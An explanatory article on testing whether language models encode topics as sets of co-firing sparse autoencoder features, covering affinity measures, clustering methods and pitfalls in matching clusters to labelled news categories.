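# Are topics encoded as sets of co-occurring features in neural networks, and how can this be tested?

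## What does it mean for a topic to be encoded as a set of features that fire together?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To predict well, it has to keep track of what the text is about. One hypothesis, which Yume Kato and Ichiro Kobayashi stated in 2025, is that a set of units represents a topic such as sport by becoming active together, and that no single unit does so alone. These units belong to a sparse autoencoder (SAE) rather than to the language model itself. An SAE is a simpler network that researchers train on the language model's internal activations.

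### Tokens, layers and neurons that respond to everything

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back in. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) describes it as the bottleneck through which earlier layers pass information to all later ones, which makes it a sensible place to look for topics. Layers also contain a step called attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, so the numbers at the last word of an article can depend on its first paragraph. The list at one token in one layer is called an activation. Because the list has a fixed length, we can treat it as a point in a space with one dimension per number.

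Interpreting a network one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction in activation space, spread over many neurons.

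A two-dimensional space has room for only two directions at right angles. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to compress five properties into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the properties were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each property was rare, it also stored extra ones, in directions that were not at right angles. This causes interference, because one property being present looks like several others being slightly present. Rare properties seldom interfere with each other, so the benefit of storing more of them outweighs the interference.

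Superposition is probably not the only reason a neuron responds to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with one neuron that can only be on or off and four situations that never coincide, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron responds to only one situation, the model must split its prediction among three tokens in the others, and the average loss over all four situations is about 0.8. If it responds to two, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the average loss drops to about 0.7. The neuron with mixed meaning therefore gives a lower loss, even though nothing in the example is in superposition.

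### How a sparse autoencoder takes an activation apart

*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) lists the assumptions behind SAEs: a network computes many properties of its input, each property has a single direction in activation space, an activation is a weighted sum of these directions, and only a few of the weights are nonzero at any one token. If these assumptions hold, one can train an SAE to find the directions.

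An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation $x$ and computes a long list $f(x)$ with one number per dictionary entry. The decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction $d_i$. A feature, in the sense that matters from here on, is one entry of this dictionary with its direction. The $b$ terms are fixed offsets, and $\sigma$ is the function that turns most of the numbers into zeros. In the SAEs of Lieberum and colleagues it works by thresholds: each feature has its own, any number below it becomes zero, and any number above it passes unchanged. Training then adjusts all the weights, thresholds included, to make this loss small:

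$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_0$$

The left-hand term measures how badly the decoder rebuilt the activation. The right-hand term counts the features with a nonzero number and charges a price $\lambda$ for each. (Other designs differ in detail. Bricken and colleagues charge for the summed size of the numbers, and so-called TopK SAEs simply keep the K largest.)

A toy example shows how the loss works. Each activation has only two numbers, and the dictionary has three features, with directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$. The encoder uses the same three directions, with zero offsets and a threshold of 1.8 for every feature. For the activation $x = (1.3, 1.5)$, the encoder computes 1.3 for feature 1, 1.5 for feature 2, and 0.6 × 1.3 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.98 for feature 3. Only feature 3 exceeds the threshold, so $f(x) = (0, 0, 1.98)$. The decoder returns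 1.98 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (1.19, 1.58), with a squared error of 0.02. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is 0.02 + 0.1 = 0.12.

Features 1 and 2 together could have rebuilt $x$ exactly, but with a penalty of 0.20 for using two features. The SAE therefore gets a lower loss by explaining the activation with one feature and treating the 1.3 and the 1.5 as interference. If $\lambda$ is lowered to 0.01, the two-feature explanation has the lower loss, 0.02 compared with 0.03 for one feature. The person who trains the SAE chooses $\lambda$, and therefore how finely the SAE divides the same activation. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe this trade-off in general in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*: a heavier penalty loses information, while a lighter one gives features that are harder to interpret.

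Real dictionaries are far larger. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons. The studies of co-occurring features mostly use Gemma Scope, a collection of ready-made SAEs that Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained on Gemma 2, a family of openly released language models. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) notes that Google has since published a successor for the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

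The dictionary width of such an SAE is its number of features, and its L0 is the average number of features active on a token. The SAE in Kato and Kobayashi's later work has a width of 16,384 and an L0 of 42, so on average about one feature in 390 is active on a token. L0 counts any feature with an activation above zero. In their own analyses, Li and colleagues, and later Kato and Kobayashi, count a feature as firing on a token only when its activation exceeds 1. Feature 3 in the toy case, with an activation of 1.98, would fire.

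Lieberum and colleagues call the entries of the dictionary "latents" and reserve "feature" for whatever the language model itself may be using. Most other authors use one word for both. It is an open question whether the two coincide. Bricken and colleagues ask whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, and they take no position. An SAE will produce dictionary entries for any activations it is trained on, so their existence is not evidence that the model uses them.

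### The hypothesis, and a sports article

Kato and Kobayashi (2025), in *An Analysis of Co-occurring Clusters Focusing on Topic Features of Documents*, start from the hypothesis that "topics are represented as co-occurring features". Two features co-occur, or co-fire, when both fire within the same window of text. The window can be a single token, a block of tokens or a whole document. Li and colleagues, who had earlier clustered features by co-occurrence, used blocks of 256 tokens.

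On this hypothesis, a model represents a topic by a set of features that fire together, though none of them represents the topic alone. For example, a newspaper story might report that a midfielder tore a hamstring in a 3–1 win and that her club must now decide whether to extend her contract. One feature fires on the score, another on the injury, another on the names of the two teams, and another on the contract. The score feature might also fire on election results, the injury feature on a hospital report, the team-name feature on a story about the club's home city, and the contract feature on a business page. All four firing on the same story would represent sport.

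The example also shows how easily co-firing arises. Suppose a third of all articles are about sport, and each of the four features fires in 60 per cent of sports articles and 10 per cent of the others, independently of the other three within each group. Seeing one feature fire raises the probability that an article is about sport from 33 to 75 per cent. Seeing two raises it to 95 per cent, and seeing all four raises it to more than 99 per cent. Any two of the features will also fire in the same article about 1.8 times as often as they would if they were independent across all articles. The same calculation would apply to the words "hamstring" and "contract" if they appeared in newspaper articles at these rates, so co-firing alone doesn't show that the model stores or uses the four features as a set.

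A second oddity is that features in the same set can fire many tokens apart, as when the score feature fires at "3–1" and the injury feature at "hamstring". Each activation belongs to one token, so the full set may never be present in any single activation. For the set to be represented in the model, rather than only assembled afterwards by a researcher, attention would have to combine the features at later tokens, a step that the short form of the hypothesis leaves out.

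### Two meanings of "topic"

A topic can be a category that people assign, as when an editor files a news story under SPORTS. It can also be a pattern that a statistical model infers from a collection of documents without seeing any labels. *Model Directions, Not Words* (Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2025) credits traditional topic models with uncovering latent themes in large text collections. The best known of these models is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan published in 2003. LDA treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a probability distribution over items, normally words. It doesn't name the topics, so a person has to look at each topic's most probable items and decide what to call it.

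Tests of the hypothesis compare inferred topics with labels assigned to the documents. In the Japanese-language paper *スパースオートエンコーダーを用いた大規模言語モデルによる文書内トピック解釈の分析*, Kato and Kobayashi (加藤 and 小林, 2026) ran LDA on 1,800 news articles, using SAE features in place of words. The articles came from the categories EDUCATION, SCIENCE and SPORTS, with 600 in each. They chose eight inferred topics, which cannot match the three labels one to one. An article can also be 70 per cent one topic and 30 per cent another under LDA, but it has only one label.

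A poor match with the editors' categories may mean that the features hold no topic structure, or that their structure is finer than those categories or cuts across them. For example, a story about a player's contract dispute has a good deal in common with other labour disputes, whatever page it appeared on. But if a match supports the hypothesis and a mismatch is taken to show that the model has subtler topics of its own, no result can count against the hypothesis. A fair test has to specify beforehand which kind of topic the features should match, and how closely.

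### Three claims of different strength

The hypothesis can be read in a weak, a middle and a strong form, and its proponents have not always meant the same one. In 2025, Kato and Kobayashi wrote that topics "are represented as" co-occurring features. In their 2026 paper, they make the much weaker assumption that the features' co-occurrence structure contains some latent structure reflecting document topics.

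The **statistical claim** is that some groups of co-firing features match topics. Supporting it requires building groups without using the topic labels, then showing on new documents that a group's firing is more closely associated with a label than the firing of random groups of the same size and overall frequency. The claim fails if the groups do no better than the random ones. One failed attempt would not settle that, because a different window or dictionary width might have worked, but being able to vary these settings also makes a chance success easier to find. Kato and Kobayashi (2025) report in their abstract a "limited but consistent correspondence" between clusters and topics, which bears only on this claim. Given the arithmetic above, the claim is easy to satisfy, since any features that react to a subject's vocabulary should pass the test.

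The **representational claim** adds that the group carries topic information that neither its individual members nor the words of the text carry. This can be tested by training simple classifiers to predict the label from the whole group, from the best single member, and from plain word counts. The claim gains support if the group predicts the label better than both alternatives, and is weakened if either does as well. But four features usually predict better than one whether or not they belong together, so a better comparison is with four features that each predict the label fairly well but have no particular tendency to fire together. If those four do as well as the group, the group's co-firing doesn't explain its advantage over a single feature.

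A failure would also be hard to interpret, because the SAE discards part of every activation. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, give this as a reason why classifiers trained on SAE features tend not to beat those trained directly on the activations. The model may still contain topic information that is missing from the features.

The **causal claim** is that the model uses the group when it processes text on the topic. According to Bricken and colleagues, a good decomposition would let researchers show both that a network has learned some property of the data and, separately, that it is using the property to produce a particular output. Matching features to labels cannot show the second, which requires an intervention. A researcher sets the group's feature values to zero while the model processes a sports story, runs the later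 layers on the altered activations, and looks at the predictions. If the causal claim is true, this should damage whatever depends on the story being about sport. The damage should be greater than that from removing an equally large and equally active group of other features, and greater than the sum of the effects of removing the members one by one. If the predictions stay the same, or if removing each feature harms only the predictions of its own words, the result counts against the claim. An unchanged output is weaker evidence than a changed one, though, because the model may carry the same information in a part of the activation that the SAE failed to capture.

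### Four rival accounts

A topic might be encoded as a single feature. The dictionary may contain a "sport" feature, in which case the co-firing of features for scores and injuries would be incidental. SAEs do learn features that look like topics. Peng and colleagues list features for climate change, drugs and the film industry from an SAE trained on news headlines. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* partly supports this view with a theoretical argument. It derives the SAE objective from a topic model similar to LDA and concludes that SAE features are "thematic components". However, its method then merges these components into larger topics, so a topic as broad as "sport" could still be a set of features. Much may depend on the dictionary width. A broad feature often splits into several narrow ones in wider dictionaries, so the same model could seem to have one sport feature when studied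 with one SAE and a set of them when studied with another.

A topic could have several features that rarely fire together because each covers a different part of it. The idea comes from concepts whose values form a continuous shape, called a manifold, in activation space. The days of the week, for example, lie on a loop. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on points of a circle could slightly reduce their loss by "tiling" the circle, with each feature covering a short stretch and firing rarely. If sport were tiled in this way, it might have separate features for football, tennis and swimming. A tennis report would activate only the tennis feature of the three, so a method that groups features by co-firing would put them in different clusters even though they belong to one topic.

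Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, compute a coupling for each pair of features, which measures how strongly the two go together after accounting for all the others. The couplings are mostly positive within a small fixed group of features that spans the whole manifold, and strongly negative between features that tile it. In a third case, which they call dilution, many redundant features have overlapping ranges and the couplings have mixed signs. The SAEs they trained on the language model Llama 3.1 8B fell into this third case. These results complicate the co-firing hypothesis, because features can belong together without ever co-firing, and features that do co-fire may together represent a single continuous object.

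A model could encode a topic in a slowly changing component of the activation, since the subject of an article can stay the same for pages while the words change from token to token. In a sports article, the features for scores and injuries would fire in addition to this component, each with its own triggers. Bhalla and colleagues mention in passing that earlier work found representations in language models that vary smoothly over time. Training an SAE on shuffled activations, as was done for Gemma Scope, does not favour such a component, because the SAE processes each token separately and its loss does not depend on which token came before.

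**Co-firing may reflect only word statistics.** If features respond to words and phrases, the features for words common in sports pages fire together because those words appear together. The resulting clusters describe newspapers and tell us little about the model. Bhalla and colleagues point out that raw co-activation mixes features that jointly represent something with concepts that merely tend to appear together in the data.

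| Account | What happens in a sports article | What predicts the topic best | What happens when one removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set of co-firing features | Several features fire in the same window, and none means sport by itself | The group, ahead of any member and of word counts | Removing the group does more damage than its members' separate removals add up to |
| One feature per topic | One feature fires in most sports articles and in few others | That feature alone | Removing the one feature is enough |
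| Features that share out a concept | One narrow feature fires (tennis, say) while its relatives stay silent | Whether any member of the family fires | Removing one member harms only its own corner of the topic |
| Slowly changing component | Part of the activation stays nearly constant across tokens | The component, at almost any token, even at "the" | Removing the component does the damage, though the single features go on firing |
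| Word statistics only | Features fire on the words typical of sport | Word counts, as well as any feature group | Removing the group harms predictions tied to its own words and nothing broader |

These accounts are compatible. A model could have a sport feature, a looser set of features that tend to fire with it, and a component that changes slowly over the text. Different topics may also be encoded in different ways.

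The choice of window can also make one account look like another. Counted token by token, the score feature and the injury feature of the imagined article hardly ever fire together, since "3–1" and "hamstring" are different tokens, so they would look like features that divide a concept between them. Counted over 256 tokens, they fire together in many sports stories. If the window covers a whole sports section, even the tennis and football features will fire together, because the section contains both kinds of report.

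## How do you measure which features fire together, and how do you group them?

To group features by co-firing, researchers first build a table with one row for each window of text and one column for each feature. A cell holds 1 if the feature fired in that window and 0 if it didn't. They then compute an affinity for every pair of features, which measures how strongly the two tend to fire together, and a clustering algorithm groups features with high affinities. They don't use topic labels at any step, because that would make the test of the statistical claim unfair. Depending on the settings, the same model can yield groups of related words, broad themes or one giant cluster.

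### Choosing the layer, the SAE and the threshold

Li and colleagues point out that many SAE features in early layers correspond to a single token. Clusters there would mostly reflect which words appear together, so a search for topics is more likely to succeed in a middle or late layer. When Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom grouped features that fire on the same token, they found that clusters became smaller and rarer as the SAE's dictionary got wider. A count of clusters therefore describes one SAE at one layer, not the whole language model.

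The next step is to choose the threshold above which a feature counts as firing. An SAE sets most feature activations to zero, so the simplest threshold is zero. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) used this threshold in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, on a model that plans a car's path from a camera image. Li and colleagues used a threshold of 1, and Clarke and colleagues used 1.5 to reduce noise when studying GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model.

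A fixed cut-off treats features unequally because some have much larger typical values than others. With a cut-off of 1, a feature that never rises above 0.9 would never count as firing, however reliable it is. Zheng and colleagues avoid this by setting each feature's threshold at the 80th percentile of its nonzero activations, so every feature fires on the strongest fifth of the tokens where it is active. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) measures how often features fire using a single threshold per SAE, the median of all positive activations pooled across features. Half of the pooled activations then count as firing, but if a feature's typical values are small, nearly all of its activations may fall below the threshold.

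It isn't obvious which rule is best. In the imagined sports article, the score feature might activate weakly on any number and strongly on "3–1", so a percentile rule would keep the useful activations. But if another feature's weak and strong activations all indicate injuries, the same rule would discard four fifths of the useful activations.

### What the window changes

With a window of one token, two features co-fire only if both respond to the same token. The groups Clarke and colleagues found this way include months of the year, phrases such as "one of" and "all of", and positions within a web address. One would expect such groups, since features active at the same word tend to describe aspects of that word and its grammar.

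Counting how often features fire near each other can reveal topics, even with a fairly short window. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) counted how often one feature fires within 16 tokens of another. They show three groups of features that match sports, clinical studies and family. They chose these groups to cover different topics and left out features that fire on very common tokens, so the examples illustrate what such groups can look like but don't show how common they are.

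Luo and colleagues also ran a more systematic experiment. For each feature, they chose as partners the eight other features whose rate of firing nearby most exceeded chance. They then joined passages of exam questions so that each passage was followed once by a new document on the same subject and once by one on a different subject. Partners of features that had fired in the first passage were more active when the subject stayed the same, for up to 256 tokens into the new document. Random features with matching firing rates showed no difference. Features paired because they fire within 16 tokens of each other can thus carry information about the subject of a much longer stretch of text. The SAEs in this experiment had an added mechanism for carrying features forward from token to token, so the result may not hold as strongly for standard SAEs.

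Li and colleagues used longer blocks of 256 tokens, and one can also count over whole documents. Wider windows can catch features that belong to the same theme but fire paragraphs apart, but they also increase the share of windows in which each feature fires. A feature that fires at random on one token in a thousand appears in 1.6 per cent of 16-token windows, 23 per cent of 256-token windows and 64 per cent of 1,024-token windows. One that fires at random on one token in a hundred appears in 92 per cent of 256-token windows. Real features tend to fire in bursts, which lowers these figures, but a long enough window will still fill the table with ones, and co-firing is then weak evidence that features are related.

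If the windows are fixed blocks, they miss pairs of features that fire on either side of a boundary, even if they are only two tokens apart. Counting within a set distance of each firing, as Luo and colleagues did, avoids this problem. But blocks give a simple table of ones and zeros, from which every measure below can be computed directly.

### Dropping features that fire too often or too rarely

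Gagvani and colleagues kept only features that fired in 0.5 to 50 per cent of driving scenes. Of the 384 features in their SAE, 125 fired too rarely and one fired too often, which left 258. They excluded the rare features because correlations based on a handful of firings are unreliable, and the frequent one because a feature active in most scenes gives little information about any particular scene.

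Rare features can produce perfectly matched pairs by accident. Suppose 1,000 features each fire in exactly one of 50,000 windows, chosen at random. Of the roughly 500,000 possible pairs, about ten will fire in the same window, and those ten will get the highest possible score on almost any affinity measure. Any filter on how often features fire must also use the same window as the rest of the analysis. A feature that fires on one token in a hundred is well under a 50 per cent limit when one counts tokens, but exceeds it when one counts blocks.

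Some positions in the text also need to be excluded. Language models place a special token at the start of each text, and Clarke and colleagues found that many features of Gemma 2 fired together on it, so they ignored firings on special tokens in that model. With wider windows, including these firings would make many unrelated features count as firing together in the first block of every document.

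Zheng and colleagues also filter features by meaning, using a language model to remove those it classifies as grammatical or irrelevant to topics. This probably makes the resulting topics easier to read, but it complicates a test of the hypothesis, because even random groups of the features that pass the filter may match topics fairly well. The random groups used for comparison should therefore come from the same filtered list.

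### From joint counts to affinities

Call the table of ones and zeros $B$. Multiplying it by itself, as $B^{\top}B$, gives a square table of counts. The entry for features $i$ and $j$ is $n_{ij}$, the number of windows in which both fired, and the diagonal holds each feature's own total, $n_i$. For 16,384 features, this comes to about 134 million distinct pairs. Together with the number of windows $N$, these counts are all one needs for the five measures that Li and colleagues compared:

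$$\text{Jaccard} = \frac{n_{ij}}{n_i + n_j - n_{ij}} \qquad \text{Dice} = \frac{2\,n_{ij}}{n_i + n_j} \qquad \text{overlap} = \frac{n_{ij}}{\min(n_i, n_j)}$$

$$\text{simple matching} = \frac{n_{ij} + n_{00}}{N} \qquad \phi = \frac{N\,n_{ij} - n_i\,n_j}{\sqrt{n_i(N-n_i)\;n_j(N-n_j)}}$$

Jaccard is the number of windows in which both features fire, divided by the number in which at least one fires. Dice divides the same joint count by the average of the two features' window counts, and always ranks pairs in the same order as Jaccard. Overlap is the share of the rarer feature's windows in which the other feature also fires. Simple matching counts every window in which the features agree, including the $n_{00}$ windows in which neither fires. Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two columns of ones and zeros. Its numerator compares the joint count with the count expected if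 the features were independent, $n_i n_j / N$.

Luo and colleagues use a simpler comparison with chance and divide the observed number of joint firings by the expected number. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, use mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether one feature fired reduces uncertainty about the other. It adds up four terms, one for each combination of firing (1) and not firing (0):

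$$\text{MI}(i,j) = \sum_{s=0}^{1}\sum_{t=0}^{1} q_{st}\,\log\frac{q_{st}}{u_s\,v_t}, \qquad \text{NMI}(i,j) = \frac{\text{MI}(i,j)}{\sqrt{H_i\,H_j}}$$

Here $q_{st}$ is the share of windows in which feature $i$ is in state $s$ and feature $j$ is in state $t$, while $u_s$ and $v_t$ are the shares for each feature on its own. $H_i$ is the entropy of feature $i$, which measures the uncertainty about whether it fires. Entropy is highest for a feature that fires in half the windows and zero for one that fires always or never. Dividing by the entropies gives normalised mutual information (NMI), which runs from 0 for independent features to 1 for features that determine each other completely.

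Two examples, each with 1,000 windows, show how much the choice of measure matters. In the first, one feature fires in 100 windows, the other in 50, and both in 40. That is eight times the 5 windows expected if they fired independently. In the second, each feature fires in 900 windows and both fire in 810, exactly the number expected by chance (90 per cent of 900).

| Measure | Totals 100 and 50, joint 40 | Totals 900 and 900, joint 810 |
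|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| Dice | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Overlap | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Simple matching | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Phi | 0.54 | 0 |
| Normalised mutual information | 0.30 | 0 |
| Observed divided by expected | 8 | 1 |

Jaccard, Dice and overlap all rank the unrelated pair above the related one because they don't correct for the base rate, which is how often each feature fires anyway. Two features that fire in almost every window will often fire together by chance, and these measures count that as a relationship. Simple matching happens to rank the two pairs correctly, but it overrates pairs that rarely fire. Two features that each fire in 10 windows and never together would score 0.98, because neither fires in the other 980. Phi, mutual information and the ratio all correctly identify the unrelated pair as independent.

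Jaccard similarity is still useful for rare features measured over single-token windows, where chance overlap is tiny. Two independent features that each fire on 1 per cent of tokens have an expected Jaccard of about 0.005, so a value of 0.36 would be far above chance. In long windows, base rates are high, so even independent features can have a high Jaccard.

Correcting for base rates can distort the scores in other ways. Phi can reach 1 only if the two features fire equally often. With totals of 100 and 50, phi is at most 0.69, even if the rarer feature never fires without the other. The limit is much lower for a broad feature and a narrow one. If a general sport feature fires in 300 windows and a tennis feature fires in 10 of those 300, phi is only 0.15, although tennis never appears without sport. Overlap is 1 for this pair, but it is also 0.9 for any rare feature paired with an unrelated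 one that fires in 900 windows. The observed-to-expected ratio favours rare features. Two features that fire once each, in the same window, have a ratio of 1,000.

Mutual information, unlike phi, does not distinguish features that fire together more often than chance from those that do so less often. If two features each fire in half the windows and never in the same one, phi is −1 but normalised mutual information (NMI) is 1, since knowing whether one fires tells you whether the other does. The effect is small for rare features. Two that each fire in 10 per cent of windows and never together have an NMI of 0.03. For frequent features, however, a graph built from mutual information may link pairs that almost never fire together, the opposite of the pairs relevant to the co-firing hypothesis. Checking the sign of phi for each link would identify these pairs.

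Even phi doesn't show why two features fire together more often than chance predicts. One possible reason is that documents differ in length. Suppose half the documents are short and half are long, and two unrelated features each fire in 10 per cent of the short ones and 50 per cent of the long ones. Each feature then fires in 30 per cent of all documents, so chance predicts that both will fire in 9 per cent, but both fire in 13 per cent. This gives a phi of 0.19, entirely because long documents give every feature more chances to fire. Using windows of equal length removes this source of affinity, but not the affinity that comes from mixing, say, English prose with computer code.

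### Turning affinities into groups

One way to form clusters is to treat the affinities as a graph. Each feature is a point, each pair has a link weighted by its affinity, and the researcher deletes all links below some cut-off. The features that can still reach each other through the remaining links form a cluster, which mathematicians call a connected component. No one has to specify how many clusters there should be, and features without strong links stay unassigned. But the cut-off largely decides the outcome, as Gagvani and colleagues found with their 258 features and phi as the affinity:

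| Cut-off for phi | Clusters with at least three features | Their sizes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1 | 238 |
| 0.35 | 4 | 64, 36, 34, 27 |
| 0.40 | 6 | 43, 29, 27, 23, 3, 3 |

The single cluster at a cut-off of 0.20 results from chaining. A path of links can put two features in the same cluster even if they have no affinity for each other. In the sports example, the contract feature might co-fire with the score feature on sports pages and with a feature for share prices on business pages. Those two links would be enough to merge the sport and business clusters. The four main clusters remained when the cut-off rose from 0.35 to 0.40, though with fewer members, which suggests that they are not just a product of one cut-off. Clarke and colleagues instead raised their cut-off until no cluster had more than 200 features. This fixes the maximum size in advance, so the size of the largest cluster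 can't count as a finding.

*Spectral clustering* keeps the weak links and looks for a way to divide the features into groups with as little total affinity between them as possible. Let $A$ be the table of affinities and $D$ a table with each feature's summed affinities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The algorithm computes $L = D - A$ and finds the eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per feature, that multiplying by $L$ only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor.

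We can use these lists to group the features. Suppose the features fall into three connected sets, with no affinity between one set and another. Then exactly three independent eigenvectors have an eigenvalue of zero, and we can choose them so that each is a nonzero constant on one set and zero on the others. If we use a feature's values in these three eigenvectors as its coordinates, all the features in a set land on the same point. With weak affinities between the sets, the points spread out into three clumps. The k-means algorithm then places $k$ centres and assigns each feature to the nearest one.

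The researcher has to choose the number of clusters, $k$. Li and colleagues set it by hand, but an algorithm set to find three clusters will return three even if the features don't divide that way. Spectral clustering also assigns every feature to a cluster, including features with little affinity to any other. The common versions adjust $L$ for each feature's total affinity, which makes very small clusters less likely. Affinities should be zero or positive, so researchers who use phi have to handle negative values, for instance by setting them to zero.

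*Leiden community detection* doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. It searches for a division that maximises a quality score, usually modularity:

$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left(A_{ij} - \frac{k_i\,k_j}{2m}\right)\delta(c_i, c_j)$$

In this formula, $k_i$ is the total weight of feature $i$'s links, $m$ is the total weight of all links in the graph, and $\delta(c_i, c_j)$ is 1 if the two features are in the same cluster and 0 otherwise. Modularity is high when the links inside clusters carry more weight than expected in a random graph where each feature has the same total link weight. The algorithm starts with each feature in its own cluster and moves features to neighbouring clusters when this raises modularity. It then checks whether any cluster should split into better-connected parts, treats each part as a single point, and repeats the process on the smaller graph until nothing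 improves. An older algorithm, Louvain, lacks the splitting step and can return clusters whose parts have no links between them.

*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) applied both algorithms to graphs that link features in different layers. Many of the communities were chains of similar features, one per layer, that were active on many of the same tokens. Community detection groups features by whatever relation the links represent, so testing the topic hypothesis requires a graph whose links represent co-firing within a suitable window.

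Maximising modularity can merge small, distinct clusters in a large graph. Merging two clusters raises the score whenever the weight between them exceeds the product of their total weights divided by $2m$, which is close to zero for small clusters in a very large graph. For example, in a graph with 20 million links of weight 1, merging two groups of eight features raises the score even if each group is fully linked internally and only one link joins them. A resolution setting can counteract this, but the researcher then again influences the number of clusters. Running another algorithm on the same features is a useful check. When Gagvani and colleagues used a different method of maximising modularity, 94.3 per cent of features received the same label as before. That figure presumably covers only clustered features, since 97 of the 258 had no cluster at the cut-off of 0.35.

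All of these methods put each feature in at most one cluster, but under the hypothesis a feature can belong to several topics. A contract feature is useful for recognising both sport and business, and a name feature may be useful for almost any topic. If the algorithm puts the contract feature in the business cluster, the sport cluster loses a feature that helps identify it. Topic models such as LDA allow a feature to belong to more than one topic.

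### A complete pipeline from 2026

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues wanted to predict what a language model would learn from training on preference data, which consist of pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. Single features of a large SAE seemed too narrow for this, so they grouped the features into clusters and used the clusters to inspect the data.

They trained an SAE with about 65,000 features on a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. On average, 128 features were active per token. The paper is inconsistent about the SAE's layer and training texts, which are layer 24 with FineWeb and LMSYS in the main text, but layer 20 with the Pile and LMSYS in the appendix.

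The clustering went as follows:

1. For each sample of the text used to train the SAE, the team recorded whether each feature fired, ignoring how strongly.
2. They computed the normalised mutual information for every pair of features.
3. They kept the top 1 per cent of pairs as weighted links and discarded the rest.
4. They ran Leiden on the resulting graph.
5. They dropped communities with fewer than four features, which left 814 clusters, and put all remaining features in a separate category that they did not use.

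Keeping a fixed percentage of pairs avoids having to choose an affinity cut-off, but it fixes the number of links instead. About 65,000 features form roughly 2.1 billion pairs, so keeping the top 1 per cent would give some 21 million links if every feature entered the graph, or about 650 per feature. This method would link features even if they all fired independently of each other. To check whether the weakest links are stronger than chance would produce, one could shuffle each feature's firings across samples and see how high the top 1 per cent of pairs then scores. Because co-occurrence is counted per sample rather than per token, the groups can reflect themes as well as wording. One cluster in the paper covers texts about Judaism and Christianity, including scripture, doctrine and worship.

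The team then kept these clusters fixed and applied them to 259,842 pairs of answers. For each cluster, they measured whether its features appeared more often in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, and predicted that training would shift the model's own answers in the same direction. The predictions accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation between clusters in how much their firing changed ($R^2 = 0.9$). This is good evidence that one can forecast changes in feature activity from the answer pairs. It would support the grouping only if random groups of the same sizes gave worse forecasts.

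The same paper also grouped features by a second method, which used how strongly they activated as well as whether they did. The team dropped features that appeared in fewer than 200 examples, compressed each remaining feature's activity across 30,000 examples into 128 numbers, and ran k-means on the result. This version's predictions were less accurate, with an $R^2$ of 0.58, but they were also of a harder kind. They covered how answers would change for particular kinds of prompt, some of which made up only about 0.1 per cent of the data. The lower $R^2$ therefore doesn't show that Leiden gives better clusters than k-means.

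## How do you check whether feature clusters match human-labelled topics?

Clusters group features, but topic labels apply to documents, so a researcher must either give each feature a topic or give each document a cluster before comparing them. The two methods can produce false matches in different ways.

### Labelling features or scoring documents

You can assign a topic to a feature by comparing how often it fires in each topic's documents with how often it fires overall. A feature that fires in 30 per cent of sports articles and 10 per cent of all articles has a ratio of three for sport, and is labelled SPORTS if no other topic has a higher ratio. The ratio corrects for features that fire often in all topics. For example, a feature for commas may fire in more sports articles than any sport feature does, but it fires just as often in other articles. You then count how many features in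 each cluster have each topic label.

A rare feature can look specific to one topic by chance. If three topics are equally common and a feature fires in three random documents, the chance that all three documents share a topic is one in nine. Among 5,000 such features, about 556 would look perfectly topic-specific. Kato and Kobayashi's 2026 study avoided this by dropping features that fired in fewer than 100 of its 1,800 articles. It also dropped features that fired in more than 35 per cent of the articles (630). Each label covers 600 articles, so a feature that fired in every sports article would have survived only if it fired in at most 30 of the other 1,200. The filter could therefore have removed an almost perfect sports feature, which matters when testing whether a cluster does better than a single feature.

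Selecting features by topic can also build the answer into the test. In their 2025 paper, Kato and Kobayashi picked out features whose firing depended strongly on the topic, clustered those again, and then compared the clusters with the topics. At the firing rates of the imagined sports article, two sport features co-fire about 1.8 times as often as chance predicts, but a sport feature and an education feature co-fire only 0.6 times as often. A clustering algorithm will separate the two kinds even if the features within each kind have nothing in common except the topic they respond to. Using new documents for the comparison would remove the effect of luck but not the effect of this selection, so the selection shouldn't use the labels at all.

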